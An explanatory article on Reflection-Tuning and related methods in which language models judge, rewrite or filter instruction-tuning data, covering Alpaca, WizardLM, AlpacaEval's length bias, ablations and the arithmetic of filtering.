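# Reflection-Tuning and Self-Evaluation: Fine-Tuning Data Made from a Model's Own Judgements

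## Fine-tuning data and who judges it

Reflection-tuning and self-evaluation are methods of preparing training data for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads examples of requests and answers and judges how good they are, and developers use those judgements to decide what the next model trains on. Much of the founding work dates from 2023 and 2024, when developers wanted an alternative to paying people to make these judgements. The judging model may be the one in training, an older copy of it, or a different, stronger model, and how to interpret a good result depends on which one is used.

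A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over a very large body of text. After this pre-training, it writes fluently but is a poor assistant. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) found that GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model, usually responded to instructions with irrelevant, repetitive text that ran past the point where an answer should end. Developers correct this by training the model further on instruction-response pairs, such as "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the answer it should learn to give, "Dodoma".

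### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the given responses. Written out token by token, the loss that Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Reflection-Tuning*, use is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log f_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here x is the instruction, y is a response of n tokens, and f with parameters θ is the probability the model assigns to each token given everything before it. If a three-token response gets probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 1.03. Training adjusts θ to lower this average across the dataset. The loss usually excludes the instruction's tokens. Wang and colleagues, for example, set the weight of these tokens to zero.

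The formula has no term for whether a response is true or useful. The response about Tanzania is wrong (the capital is Dodoma), yet training on it pushes the model towards "Dar es Salaam" as strongly as a correct pair would push it towards "Dodoma". Any quality control has to happen before training, when the pairs are chosen.

Some training methods instead use preference pairs, each consisting of an instruction and two responses, one marked as better. Developers can train a separate reward model on these pairs to give the better response a higher score, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They can also train the language model directly on the pairs, as in direct preference optimization.

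### Data from people

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the standard example of fine-tuning on human demonstrations and rankings. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of a good answer. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 preference pairs. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. However, two contractors agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

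The most obvious reason to look for a substitute for human work is cost. On the PyPI page for the evaluation tool *AlpacaEval*, its developers report that 1,000 human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours, while GPT-4 does the same job for $13.60 in about 24 minutes. Human-written data is also limited in range. Wang and colleagues point out that people asked to invent tasks tend to produce familiar ones, and *WizardLM* (2023) adds that annotators tire, that few of them are experts, and that the instructions they write are mostly easy or moderately difficult. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) go further in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, arguing that human judgement may cap what a model can learn, so a model that is to exceed people needs feedback from something better than people.

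### Data from models

Self-Instruct was an early attempt to let a model write nearly all of the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues started a pool of tasks by writing 175 by hand. At each step they showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the growing pool, six written by people and two by the model, and had it write more. GPT-3 then supplied inputs and outputs for the new tasks, and a filter rejected instructions that overlapped too much with existing ones. This produced 52,445 instructions. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, measured by overlap with reference answers. An early InstructGPT model scored 40.8.

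Many of the outputs were nonetheless poor. One of the paper's authors checked 200 examples by hand and found that the instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%.

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) simplified the recipe and used a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to write the data. They obtained 52,000 pairs for under $500 and used them to fine-tune LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. The resulting model, Alpaca, is the one that made the mistake about Tanzania. In a blind comparison by the five students on the team, Alpaca won 90 times and text-davinci-003 won 89.

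The WizardLM dataset starts from Alpaca's pairs and makes the instructions harder. In each of four rounds, ChatGPT received an instruction and one of six rewriting prompts, chosen at random. Five of these prompts deepen the task, for example by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps, and the sixth asks for a new and rarer task in the same domain. ChatGPT also wrote the responses, and in one filtering step it judged whether the new instruction added anything to the old one. This produced 250,000 instructions, and the experiments in *WizardLM* used 70,000 of them. Later methods for repairing or filtering data usually started from Alpaca or the 70,000-pair WizardLM set.

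### Models as judges

To use a model as a judge, a developer gives it a prompt containing the instruction, the response and the criteria for a good response. The model can output a score, a choice between two responses or a written criticism. Yuan and colleagues prompted the model to award up to five points in total, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and to write a justification of at most 100 words before giving the score.

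The case for trusting such verdicts rests largely on their agreement with human judgements. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, traces the practice to a 2023 study that found more than 80% agreement between GPT-4 and human preferences. Models that write better also seem to judge better. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by the accuracy of their verdicts, using GPT-4o as the standard for both. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of instructions and 0.97 on a harder, more technical one (1 would be a perfect match). But the researchers first discarded more than half of the test comparisons because GPT-4o changed its choice when the two responses swapped places. A correlation across models also doesn't show that any one of them can spot its own errors, though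 it does explain why a developer with a weak model would want to use a strong one as the judge.

### Three arrangements called "self"

The literature uses "self" loosely, and at least three set-ups go under the name.

In the strictest form of self-evaluation, the same weights write and judge the responses. Yuan and colleagues had a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B write four responses to each new prompt and score each one three times. The responses with the highest and lowest average scores became a preference pair. Training on 3,964 such pairs produced the next model, which then wrote and scored its own responses, so the judge changed each round. The process still depended on outside sources, because people had written the initial training examples and a separate, fixed model wrote the new prompts.

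An earlier or frozen copy of the model can also do the judging. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a seed model writes an instruction that each human-written web document could answer, then selects the best instruction-document pairs to train its successor. A frozen judge cannot drift during training, but it cannot improve either, and Yuan and colleagues object to the frozen reward models of the usual human-feedback method for that reason.

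The judge can also be a separate, stronger teacher model. In the first Reflection-Tuning paper, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT, which they call the oracle, criticise and rewrite the Alpaca and WizardLM pairs, and then trained Llama 2 7B on the result. They appeal to language models' capacity for self-improvement, but their method improves the smaller Llama model and leaves ChatGPT's weights unchanged.

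This last arrangement is partly distillation, that is, training a weaker model to copy a better one. A rewritten response contains the teacher's knowledge and phrasing, so the student may improve simply by imitating a better model. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger InstructGPT model write new answers to their existing instructions, with no judging, the student trained on those answers did 10% better, and they called the procedure distillation. The student also picks up the teacher's habits. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, like those of the model that had written its data.

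An experiment can attribute an improvement to the judging itself only if it includes a comparison in which the same teacher answers the original instructions without criticising anything. *WizardLM* contains a control close to this. Before comparing its dataset with Alpaca's, it replaced Alpaca's responses with new ones from ChatGPT, so that the datasets differed in their instructions and not in which model had answered them. Distillation is a weaker explanation when the teacher only discards pairs or chooses between the student's own responses, because the student then never sees the teacher's text. Using a teacher's outputs can also raise contractual issues. In 2023 OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason Alpaca barred commercial use.

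### What a judgement does to a pair

A judge's verdict can change the training data in four ways. The table applies each to the Tanzania pair, first with a judge that catches the error and then with one that makes the same error.

| Use of the judgement | What enters the data if the judge is right | What enters if the judge shares the error |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the pair | "What is the capital of Tanzania, and which city was it before?" with the response "Dodoma, which replaced Dar es Salaam in 1974" | A fuller and more polished answer that still names Dar es Salaam |
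| Select pairs | Nothing; the pair scores one point out of five and drops out | The original pair |
| Rank responses | A preference pair with "Dodoma" marked as better than "Dar es Salaam" | The same two responses with the mark on the wrong one |
| Train on the critique | A request to assess the answer, with the response "Incorrect: this is the largest city, not the capital" | The same request, with praise as the response |

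Selection is the most limited of these methods because it can only remove bad answers. In the Self-Instruct data, only 54% of the sampled examples were valid in every field, so a perfect selector would have discarded nearly half. Ranking needs at least one better response among the candidates. Rewriting can add facts that were not in the original dataset, which is powerful if the teacher model is knowledgeable but risky otherwise. Training on critiques has a different aim, which is to teach the student model to produce assessments as well as answers.

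### AlpacaEval

Many results in this field are win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. The tested model and a fixed baseline both answer every instruction, and a judge model compares each pair of answers. The win rate is the judge's average preference for the tested model, expressed as a percentage, so a model identical to the baseline scores 50.

AlpacaEval has two versions, and their scores are not comparable. According to the PyPI documentation, the original 2023 version used text-davinci-003 as the baseline and GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0, from January 2024, uses GPT-4 Turbo for both, and uses the judge's probability for each answer instead of a yes-or-no choice. Alpaca 7B scores 26.5% on the first version and 2.6% on the second.

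Both versions reward length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise and then to be as detailed as possible, and its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$q(y=1) = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

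The left side is the probability that the judge prefers the tested model m to the baseline b. The θ terms stand for the general strength of the two models. The middle term depends on the difference in length between their answers z, scaled by its standard deviation, and the tanh function flattens the effect of large differences. The last term adjusts for the difficulty γ of instruction x. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been the same length.

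With the correction, the same change of prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also brought the ranking of models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 in 2024. Scores could still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's length-controlled score ranged from 23% to 29% as the researchers varied the length they asked for.

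Length is also the only bias that the correction removes. The PyPI documentation warns that the judge gives more weight to style than to factual accuracy, and that it may favour models trained on its own outputs. The second warning is a concern for work in which ChatGPT or GPT-4 improves the training data and GPT-4 then judges the resulting models. Dubois and colleagues found some reassurance in a small check, in which three different judges ranked the same five models in the same order and one of the judges, Claude 3 Opus, rated GPT-4 Turbo above itself.

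Small differences in score deserve little weight. On the original leaderboard, the standard error for mid-ranking models was around 1.5 points. Ayyagari ran a fixed judge ten times on identical AlpacaEval 2 answers, at the setting meant to remove randomness, and measured a verdict flip rate of 5.3%. The flips mostly averaged out over the whole benchmark, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. But in a ranking of ten models, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant, mainly because the number of prompts in a benchmark is limited.

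## Rewriting instruction-response pairs with Reflection-Tuning

In October 2023, Li and colleagues reported a gain of about fifty points on AlpacaEval from fine-tuning on a version of the Alpaca dataset whose 52,002 instruction-response pairs ChatGPT had rewritten. They named the method Reflection-Tuning and took the result as proof that language models can check and refine their own work. The gain is too large to be noise, but ChatGPT's criticism of the original pairs is only one possible cause. The rewritten answers also came from a stronger model than the originals and were almost six times as long.

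### Self-Refine: criticism without training

A few months earlier, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had tried a similar loop of criticism and revision without training anything. A single model M drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it:

$$y_0 = M(p_{gen} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{fb} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{refine} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

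Here x is the request, y_t is the answer after t revisions, and fb_t is the criticism of that answer. The three p terms are prompts, and the double bar joins pieces of text. At each revision the model receives all its earlier drafts and criticisms. The loop runs at most four times.

The results depended heavily on the task. With GPT-4, revised replies won 74.6% of comparisons in a dialogue task. When the model had to fit up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, its score rose from 15 to 45. Its mathematics score barely changed, from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, because for 94% of the mathematics problems ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source indicated which answers were wrong, the gain exceeded five points.

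They also measured how much the criticism itself contributes. In a task of inventing acronyms for titles, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with no revision and 48.0 when it revised without any criticism. Generic criticism raised the score to 54.0 and specific criticism to 56.4. Nearly half of the total improvement came from revision alone, which is a good reason to want a similar control whenever someone credits criticism with improving a dataset.

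### The two rewriting steps

Reflection-Tuning applies criticism to training data instead of to answers for users. A teacher model g, here ChatGPT, works through an existing dataset, and a student model then trains on the rewritten pairs. The criticisms themselves do not enter the training data. (Reflection 70B, a 2024 model whose developer also used the name "Reflection-Tuning", did train on written reflection.)

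The first step concerns the instruction. ChatGPT receives the original pair (x⁰, y⁰) and five criteria, c₁ to c₅: the complexity of the topic, the level of detail required, the knowledge required, the ambiguity of the instruction, and whether it involves logical reasoning or problem-solving. It writes a criticism z for each criterion, and then a new instruction with a new response:

$$[z_1^{ins}, \dots, z_5^{ins}] \sim g(z_1^{ins}, \dots, z_5^{ins} \mid x^0, y^0, c_1^{ins}, \dots, c_5^{ins})$$

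$$[x^{ins}, y^{ins}] \sim g(x^{ins}, y^{ins} \mid x^0, y^0, c_1^{ins}, \dots, c_5^{ins}, z_1^{ins}, \dots, z_5^{ins})$$

The tilde means that the left side is sampled from the model's output, given everything to the right of the bar. In practice, ChatGPT writes the criticisms and the new pair as one continuous text, so the criticisms act as a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that shapes what the model writes next.

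Li and colleagues regarded the response from this step as still not good enough, so in the second step ChatGPT criticises it for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and writes a better one:

$$y^{res} \sim g(y^{res} \mid x^{ins}, y^{ins}, c_1^{res}, \dots, c_4^{res}, z_1^{res}, \dots, z_4^{res})$$

The recycled pair is (x^ins, y^res), the instruction from the first step and the response from the second. An invented example in the style of Alpaca shows how far a pair can travel:

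| Stage | Instruction | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | What is the boiling point of water? | 100 degrees Celsius. |
| After the first step | Why does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain, and at what temperature does it boil at 3,000 metres? | The air pressure is lower there, so water boils at about 90 °C. |
| After the second step | (unchanged) | Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the surrounding air. At sea level this happens at 100 °C. The boiling point falls by roughly 1 °C for every 300 metres of height, so at 3,000 metres it is about 90 °C. Food takes longer to cook as a result. |

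In the first step, ChatGPT might criticize the question for needing only one fact, involving no reasoning and not stating the air pressure. In the second, it might criticize the answer for not explaining why pressure matters or where the estimate comes from. The final pair contains much more physics than the original. But the original answer was already good, and rewriting it removes an example of answering a simple question in a few words from the student model's training data.

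### Prompts that presuppose a fault

*Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, includes the full prompts. The opening message describes ChatGPT as a "helpful, precise but picky assistant". The first question in the instruction prompt is "Why this instruction is not good?" ChatGPT must then explain why the answer is not good either, and why "this bad instruction leads to a bad answer". Next, it must write a new instruction that is "complex and difficult to answer directly" and answer it in as much detail as possible. With the response prompt, ChatGPT must explain why the answer is not good and write a better one, "new and complete, as detailed as possible".

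Neither prompt lets ChatGPT reply that the pair is fine. ChatGPT has to find a fault even when the answer is correct and complete, and the easiest one to find in a short answer is a lack of detail. By contrast, *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025), a paper on training data for models that interpret images, uses a rewriting prompt that forbids any change of meaning and allows an answer to stand if its style is already suitable. The model then reviews each rewrite to check that nothing has been added or left out.

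To compare finished models, the group asked GPT-4 to rate answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, the same four qualities that ChatGPT had been told to improve in the training responses. A student model trained on this data has in effect been trained to meet the criteria used to grade it. This mainly weakens the group's own pairwise comparisons, since AlpacaEval uses a different prompt.

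### What happened to the data

Li and colleagues recycled both Alpaca and the 70,000-pair WizardLM set, and measured the data before and after. Lengths are averages in tokens.

| Dataset | Instruction length | Response length | Response perplexity, no instruction | Response perplexity, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, original | 20.7 | 65.5 | 82.6 | 49.2 |
| Alpaca, recycled | 37.9 | 377.2 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
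| WizardLM, original | 123.0 | 348.5 | 17.0 | 7.5 |
| WizardLM, recycled | 66.9 | 518.7 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Reflection-Tuning lengthened Alpaca's short instructions and shortened WizardLM's long ones by almost half. The researchers took this as a sign that the method adapts to the dataset. Responses got longer in both datasets.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 82.6 corresponds to a loss of 4.41 and a perplexity of 4.5 to a loss of 1.50. The perplexities here come from Llama 2 before any fine-tuning.

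Longer responses alone would produce much of the fall from 82.6 to 4.5, so the fall is not good evidence that quality rose. Without the question, a one-word answer such as "Dodoma" is almost impossible to predict, whereas most words in a long explanation are easy to predict from the words before them. ChatGPT's prose is also very regular, which makes it easier to predict. The measure does not assess whether the response is true.

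Predictable text may still be easier to learn from. *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier proposal that, among several valid responses to the same question, those with lower perplexity make better training data. The paper improves on this by measuring how closely a response resembles what the student model would have written. Recycled data may therefore help partly because its style resembles the student's own, whether or not its content is better.

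*Refinement Provenance Inference* (2026) found that a fine-tuned student model's token probabilities reveal whether its training prompts had been rewritten by a language model. The detection method also worked with other rewriting models and other students.

### The 2023 results

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each recycled dataset for three epochs (passes through the data). On the original version of AlpacaEval, the model trained on recycled Alpaca scored 76.99%, compared with 26.46% for Alpaca 7B, and the model trained on recycled WizardLM scored 78.88%. On 80 questions from another test set, GPT-4 preferred the recycled Alpaca model to the one trained on the original data 88.75% of the time. For WizardLM, it preferred the recycled model 81.25% of the time.

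The researchers also used four benchmarks with known answers, so a judge model's bias could not affect the scores. These cover school science (ARC), common sense (HellaSwag), knowledge of 57 subjects (MMLU) and resistance to popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA). The average score rose from 50.21 for Alpaca to 56.18 for the recycled version, and from 54.18 to 56.21 for WizardLM. The largest change was on ARC, where Alpaca's score rose from 42.65 to 53.92.

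Part of this improvement probably came from the base model rather than the data. Stanford's researchers built the Alpaca 7B on the leaderboards from the first LLaMA, whereas the recycled models started from Llama 2. Some of the gain on MMLU, from 41.73 to 47.55, could easily reflect what Llama 2 had learned in pre-training. A fairer comparison is with Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta built on the same base with extensive human feedback. It scored 71.37% on AlpacaEval, with answers slightly longer than those of the recycled Alpaca model, and averaged 56.34 on the four benchmarks. Recycled Alpaca matched Meta's model on factual tests and beat it by almost six points on GPT-4's preferences, without using any human rankings.

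Long answers must have helped the recycled Alpaca model's score on AlpacaEval. Its answers were 3.5 times as long as Alpaca's, GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, and the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval did not yet exist. But length does not explain the whole score. LIMA 7B, trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, wrote even longer answers and scored only 41.29%, while ChatGPT scored 89.37% with answers about 60% as long as the recycled model's.

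### Self-improvement or a better teacher?

Li and colleagues call this self-improvement, but the term fits the Alpaca experiment poorly because ChatGPT was replacing the output of a weaker model, text-davinci-003. ChatGPT beats text-davinci-003 in 89% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so training the student on ChatGPT's answers instead would probably have raised its score even without any critique.

"Self" fits the WizardLM experiment better, since ChatGPT had written the original responses. The benchmark average rose by 2 points in that experiment, compared with 6 for Alpaca. The two recycled models scored nearly the same on every measure, although one dataset's original responses were five times as long as the other's. This is consistent with the outcome depending mostly on the teacher and the base model, which both experiments shared, and only a little on the data being recycled.

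Neither the 2023 paper nor its 2024 successor includes a control student trained on ChatGPT's fresh answers to the original instructions, so neither can separate the effect of reflection from that of distillation.

*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) points out that a strong model's answers combine knowledge from pre-training with instruction-following skill from later training. Its method, CoDIT, generates responses by contrasting a fine-tuned model with its own pre-trained version, which suppresses what the two share and amplifies what the later training added. Models trained on these responses did better on several benchmarks than models trained on existing public datasets.

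### Rewriting responses matters more than rewriting instructions

The 2024 paper includes a useful ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter. Li and colleagues trained several 7B models on different versions of the WizardLM data, and GPT-4 compared each one with their final model. For the final model's data, the student had also accepted or rejected each rewrite. The score is the final model's wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons, plus one. A score of 1 means the two models are equal, and a higher score means the other model is weaker.

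| Training data of the rival model | Score on 218 test instructions | Score on 1,030 test instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original WizardLM | 1.560 | 1.556 |
| Instruction step only | 1.546 | 1.548 |
| Response step only | 1.087 | 1.078 |
| Both steps | 1.069 | 1.044 |

Rewriting only the instructions brought almost no improvement, while rewriting the responses closed most of the gap. The paper's explanation is that the student learns to reproduce the responses, so changes to them have a direct effect. WizardLM's instructions were also already elaborate. Rewriting Alpaca's much simpler instructions might have helped more, but the group did not run the ablation on Alpaca. The comparison is also indirect, because the four models were never tested against one another.

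This ablation is close to the missing control because the instruction step also produces a new ChatGPT answer, which has not yet been critiqued. Students trained on those answers did about as well as students trained on the original WizardLM responses, which ChatGPT had also written. Results improved only when ChatGPT rewrote an answer. A change of teacher cannot explain this, so for WizardLM the second pass does seem to have helped.

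The effect of the criticism is less certain. In the second pass, ChatGPT could expand its draft as well as correct the listed faults, and GPT-4 was instructed to reward detail when judging, so longer responses may have scored better even without the corrections. An experiment in which ChatGPT lengthened its drafts without any criticism would help to test this.

Human judges preferred the final model less often than GPT-4 did. Three people compared it with the original WizardLM 7B on 108 instructions, and by majority vote it won 57 times (53%), tied 23 times and lost 28 times (26%). In GPT-4's comparisons with a model trained on the original WizardLM data, the final model won 69% of the time and lost 13%.

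### Fresh answers against rewritten ones

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) made the direct comparison in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, a study of what chatbots can learn from dissatisfied users. They selected replies from real conversation logs that users had complained about or asked to change, then had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, write two kinds of replacement. It was given only the user's original request for the first kind, and also the unsatisfactory reply and the user's complaint for the second.

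On one of the two sets of logs, a reward model that could see the complaint scored fresh answers above the old reply 81% of the time and rewrites above it 89% of the time. But it scored rewrites above fresh answers only 48% of the time, and that fell to 19% when it saw only the original request.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7B models, Vicuna and Mistral, on each kind of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, the models trained on rewrites scored 0.15 to 0.55 points higher out of ten in three of the four comparisons and tied in the fourth. On WildBench, which uses longer and harder requests from real users, the models trained on fresh answers scored 4 to 20 points higher in all four comparisons. Vicuna trained on rewrites even scored slightly below Vicuna with no extra training. The researchers suggest that a model trained to anticipate complaints may learn to guess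 at unstated wishes, and so follow clear instructions less closely.

The study shows that a stronger model's fresh answers can produce most of the improvement by themselves, and sometimes more improvement than rewriting does. Reflection-Tuning's criticism may still have been useful, because it came from a model working through a list of criteria, while the complaints in this study came from users, who are often vague.

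A different experiment from the same year supports rewriting. In *Refine-n-Judge*, Cayir, Tao and colleagues (2025) had one model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, criticise a training response, rewrite it and compare the two versions. If the model chose the new version, it repeated the process from there. Otherwise, it stopped. GPT-4 preferred the final version to a fresh answer from the same model in 85% to 89% of comparisons on three datasets. In the acronym task, which has right and wrong answers, accuracy was 81.2% with the method and 74.8% for fresh answers. This smaller difference is more trustworthy because it does not depend on GPT-4's judgement.

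Without the judge's comparison step, the model kept rewriting whether or not the answer improved, and answers became wordier. After several rounds, GPT-4 preferred the version with a judge up to 72.5% of the time. However, the judge was poor at deciding when to stop. Its choices were perfectly consistent for the first revision but close to random when it compared the last accepted answer with the one it had rejected.

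Students trained on the refined data improved modestly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on the public dataset TULU, and 37.5 after training on the refined version. For Llama 3.3 70B, the scores were 51.7 and 54.3. When the 70B model also does the refining, this 2.6-point gain is self-improvement. Cayir and colleagues did not train a student on fresh answers, so the effect of rewriting on the student is again partly unknown.

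### Telling the critic what to look for

Reflection-Tuning uses the same few general criteria for every pair. Later tests of revision suggest this is a serious weakness, because models are much better at fixing faults than at finding them. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in fields such as law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passed only if it met all of them.

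When the models revised their answers unaided over five turns, their scores changed by between −2.5 and +2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, went from 29.5% to 31.3%. It reached 75.8% when it was given the full checklist but not told which items it had failed, and 94.7% when it was told exactly which ones. These were leading models in 2025, far stronger than the ChatGPT that rewrote Alpaca. The checklists came largely from reference answers, so they included information about each problem that a general instruction to consider accuracy and detail cannot provide.

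A rewriter can also get such information from a source text. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction* (2025), a model reads a web page and writes an instruction that the page could answer. It drafts a response from its own knowledge, then revises the draft using the page. The revision keeps the draft's fluent style but takes its facts from the page, so it depends much less on what the model already knows.

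*FINEST* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how specific the guidance needs to be. The researchers collected three models' answers to sensitive questions in Korean, such as those about euthanasia, and defined ten types of error in three categories. Content errors include bias and disrespect for other opinions. Logic errors include missing steps and repetition. Appropriateness errors are failures to answer the question or consider its context. GPT-4o then rewrote 3,000 answers under four conditions. The table shows the change in the share of sentences containing an error.

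| Guidance for the rewrite | Content | Logic | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.6% | −8.7% | −21.3% |
| Definitions of the error types | −34.7% | −6.6% | −13.7% |
| Definitions and a list of errors in the answer | −38.2% | −12.4% | −24.2% |
| Definitions and a score with reasons for each category | −29.1% | −15.7% | −33.1% |

For content, defining the errors brought most of the possible gain. For logic and appropriateness, definitions alone did worse than no guidance, and GPT-4o did clearly better only when given an evaluation of the particular answer. That evaluation also came from GPT-4o, so the same model found the faults, corrected them and measured the improvement. Human annotators provide some independent support, since they preferred the score-guided rewrite to the original in 88% of 150 comparisons. But they did not compare it with a plain rewrite, and Oh and colleagues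 did not train a student model on any of the results.

Most of the answers that did not benefit from rewriting were already good. When annotators preferred the original, it usually had fewer errors and higher scores to begin with, so Oh and colleagues conclude that a pipeline should first check whether an answer needs rewriting. Li and colleagues had already done part of this in 2024 by letting the student model accept or reject each of the teacher's rewrites.

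## Selecting which pairs to keep

When a judge only accepts or rejects pairs, the quality of the dataset depends on what share of the pairs were good to begin with and how often the judge accepts good and bad ones. Suppose 60% of the responses are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 pairs, it keeps 54 right and 12 wrong, so the kept set is 82% right. Now suppose the questions are harder and the wrong answers more plausible, so that only 20% of the responses are right and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 90% of the wrong ones. It then keeps 19 right and 72 wrong, so the kept set is 21% right, compared with 20% before filtering.

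If p is the share of right responses before filtering, t the share of right responses that the judge accepts, and f its false-positive rate (the share of wrong responses that it accepts), then the share p′ after filtering is

$$p' = \frac{pt}{pt + (1-p)f} \qquad \text{or, in odds,} \qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{t}{f}$$

The filter multiplies the odds that a response is right by t/f, which is 3 in the easy case and 1.06 in the hard one. Rejecting more wrong answers therefore improves the kept set much more than accepting every right one. In the easy case, increasing t from 90% to 100% raises the share of right answers in the kept set from 82% to 83%, while cutting f from 30% to 10% raises it to 93%.

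Few papers measure these rates, but Li and colleagues at Meta did in their 2023 work on instruction backtranslation, which paired web texts with model-written instructions. One researcher labelled 250 pairs by hand, 20% of them as high quality, and the group compared three judges on all 250. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the other figures. Each judge's win rate is that of a 7B LLaMA, trained on 100 of the pairs the judge selected, against text-davinci-003.

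| Judge | Good pairs among those kept | Good pairs accepted | False-positive rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 44% | 9% | 3% | 35.7% |
| Model after one round of training | 52% | 44% | 10% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 3% | 41.0% |

The seed model kept only one in ten of the good pairs, but their share among the pairs it kept was more than double their share among all candidates. With half a million candidates, a judge can miss most of the good pairs and still select enough of them. The win rates rise in the expected order, but each has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the order could be due to chance.

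### Asking a model for a grade

The simplest selection method is to prompt a model for a grade. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of all 52,002 Alpaca responses from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 pairs that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 rated LLaMA models trained on this subset above models trained on the full dataset or on 9,000 random pairs. Three people also compared the 13B models on 160 prompts. By majority vote, the AlpaGasus model won 63 comparisons, tied 64 and lost 33.

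ChatGPT's grades were coarse. Lowering the cut-off to 4.0 kept about 39,000 pairs, so more than half of the dataset had scored exactly 4. A model trained on those 39,000 pairs was about as good as one trained on the full dataset. The filter also removed a larger share of the programming pairs (88%) than of all pairs (82%), and the resulting 7B model was no better than Alpaca at coding.

The 7B model also did worse on MMLU, a test of knowledge, scoring 38.8 after training on the selected pairs and 40.9 after training on all of them, although it gained slightly on three other benchmarks. The model trained on 9,000 random pairs scored 36.9 on MMLU. Shrinking the dataset seems to have lowered the score by about four points, and choosing the pairs by grade recovered about half of that.

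Choosing the pairs with the longest responses is a much cruder rule than using ChatGPT's grades, but it worked better. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 7B on the 1,000 Alpaca pairs with the longest responses. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred this model to one trained on the 1,000 pairs that ChatGPT graded highest. It also beat a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 hand-picked examples, winning 46.3% of GPT-4's comparisons and losing 28.3%. Most of the 1,000 longest responses had a grade of only 3.5, so AlpaGasus's filter would have removed them.

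Judges that favour long answers could explain part of the success of the model trained on the longest responses, but probably not all of it. The LIMA model's answers were about as long as that model's. People told to ignore length preferred the longest-response model to one trained on all of Alpaca in 71% of 425 comparisons. On factual benchmarks, it scored about the same as the AlpaGasus and LIMA models, or slightly better. Any selection method therefore needs a comparison with simply taking the longest responses, which many papers lack.

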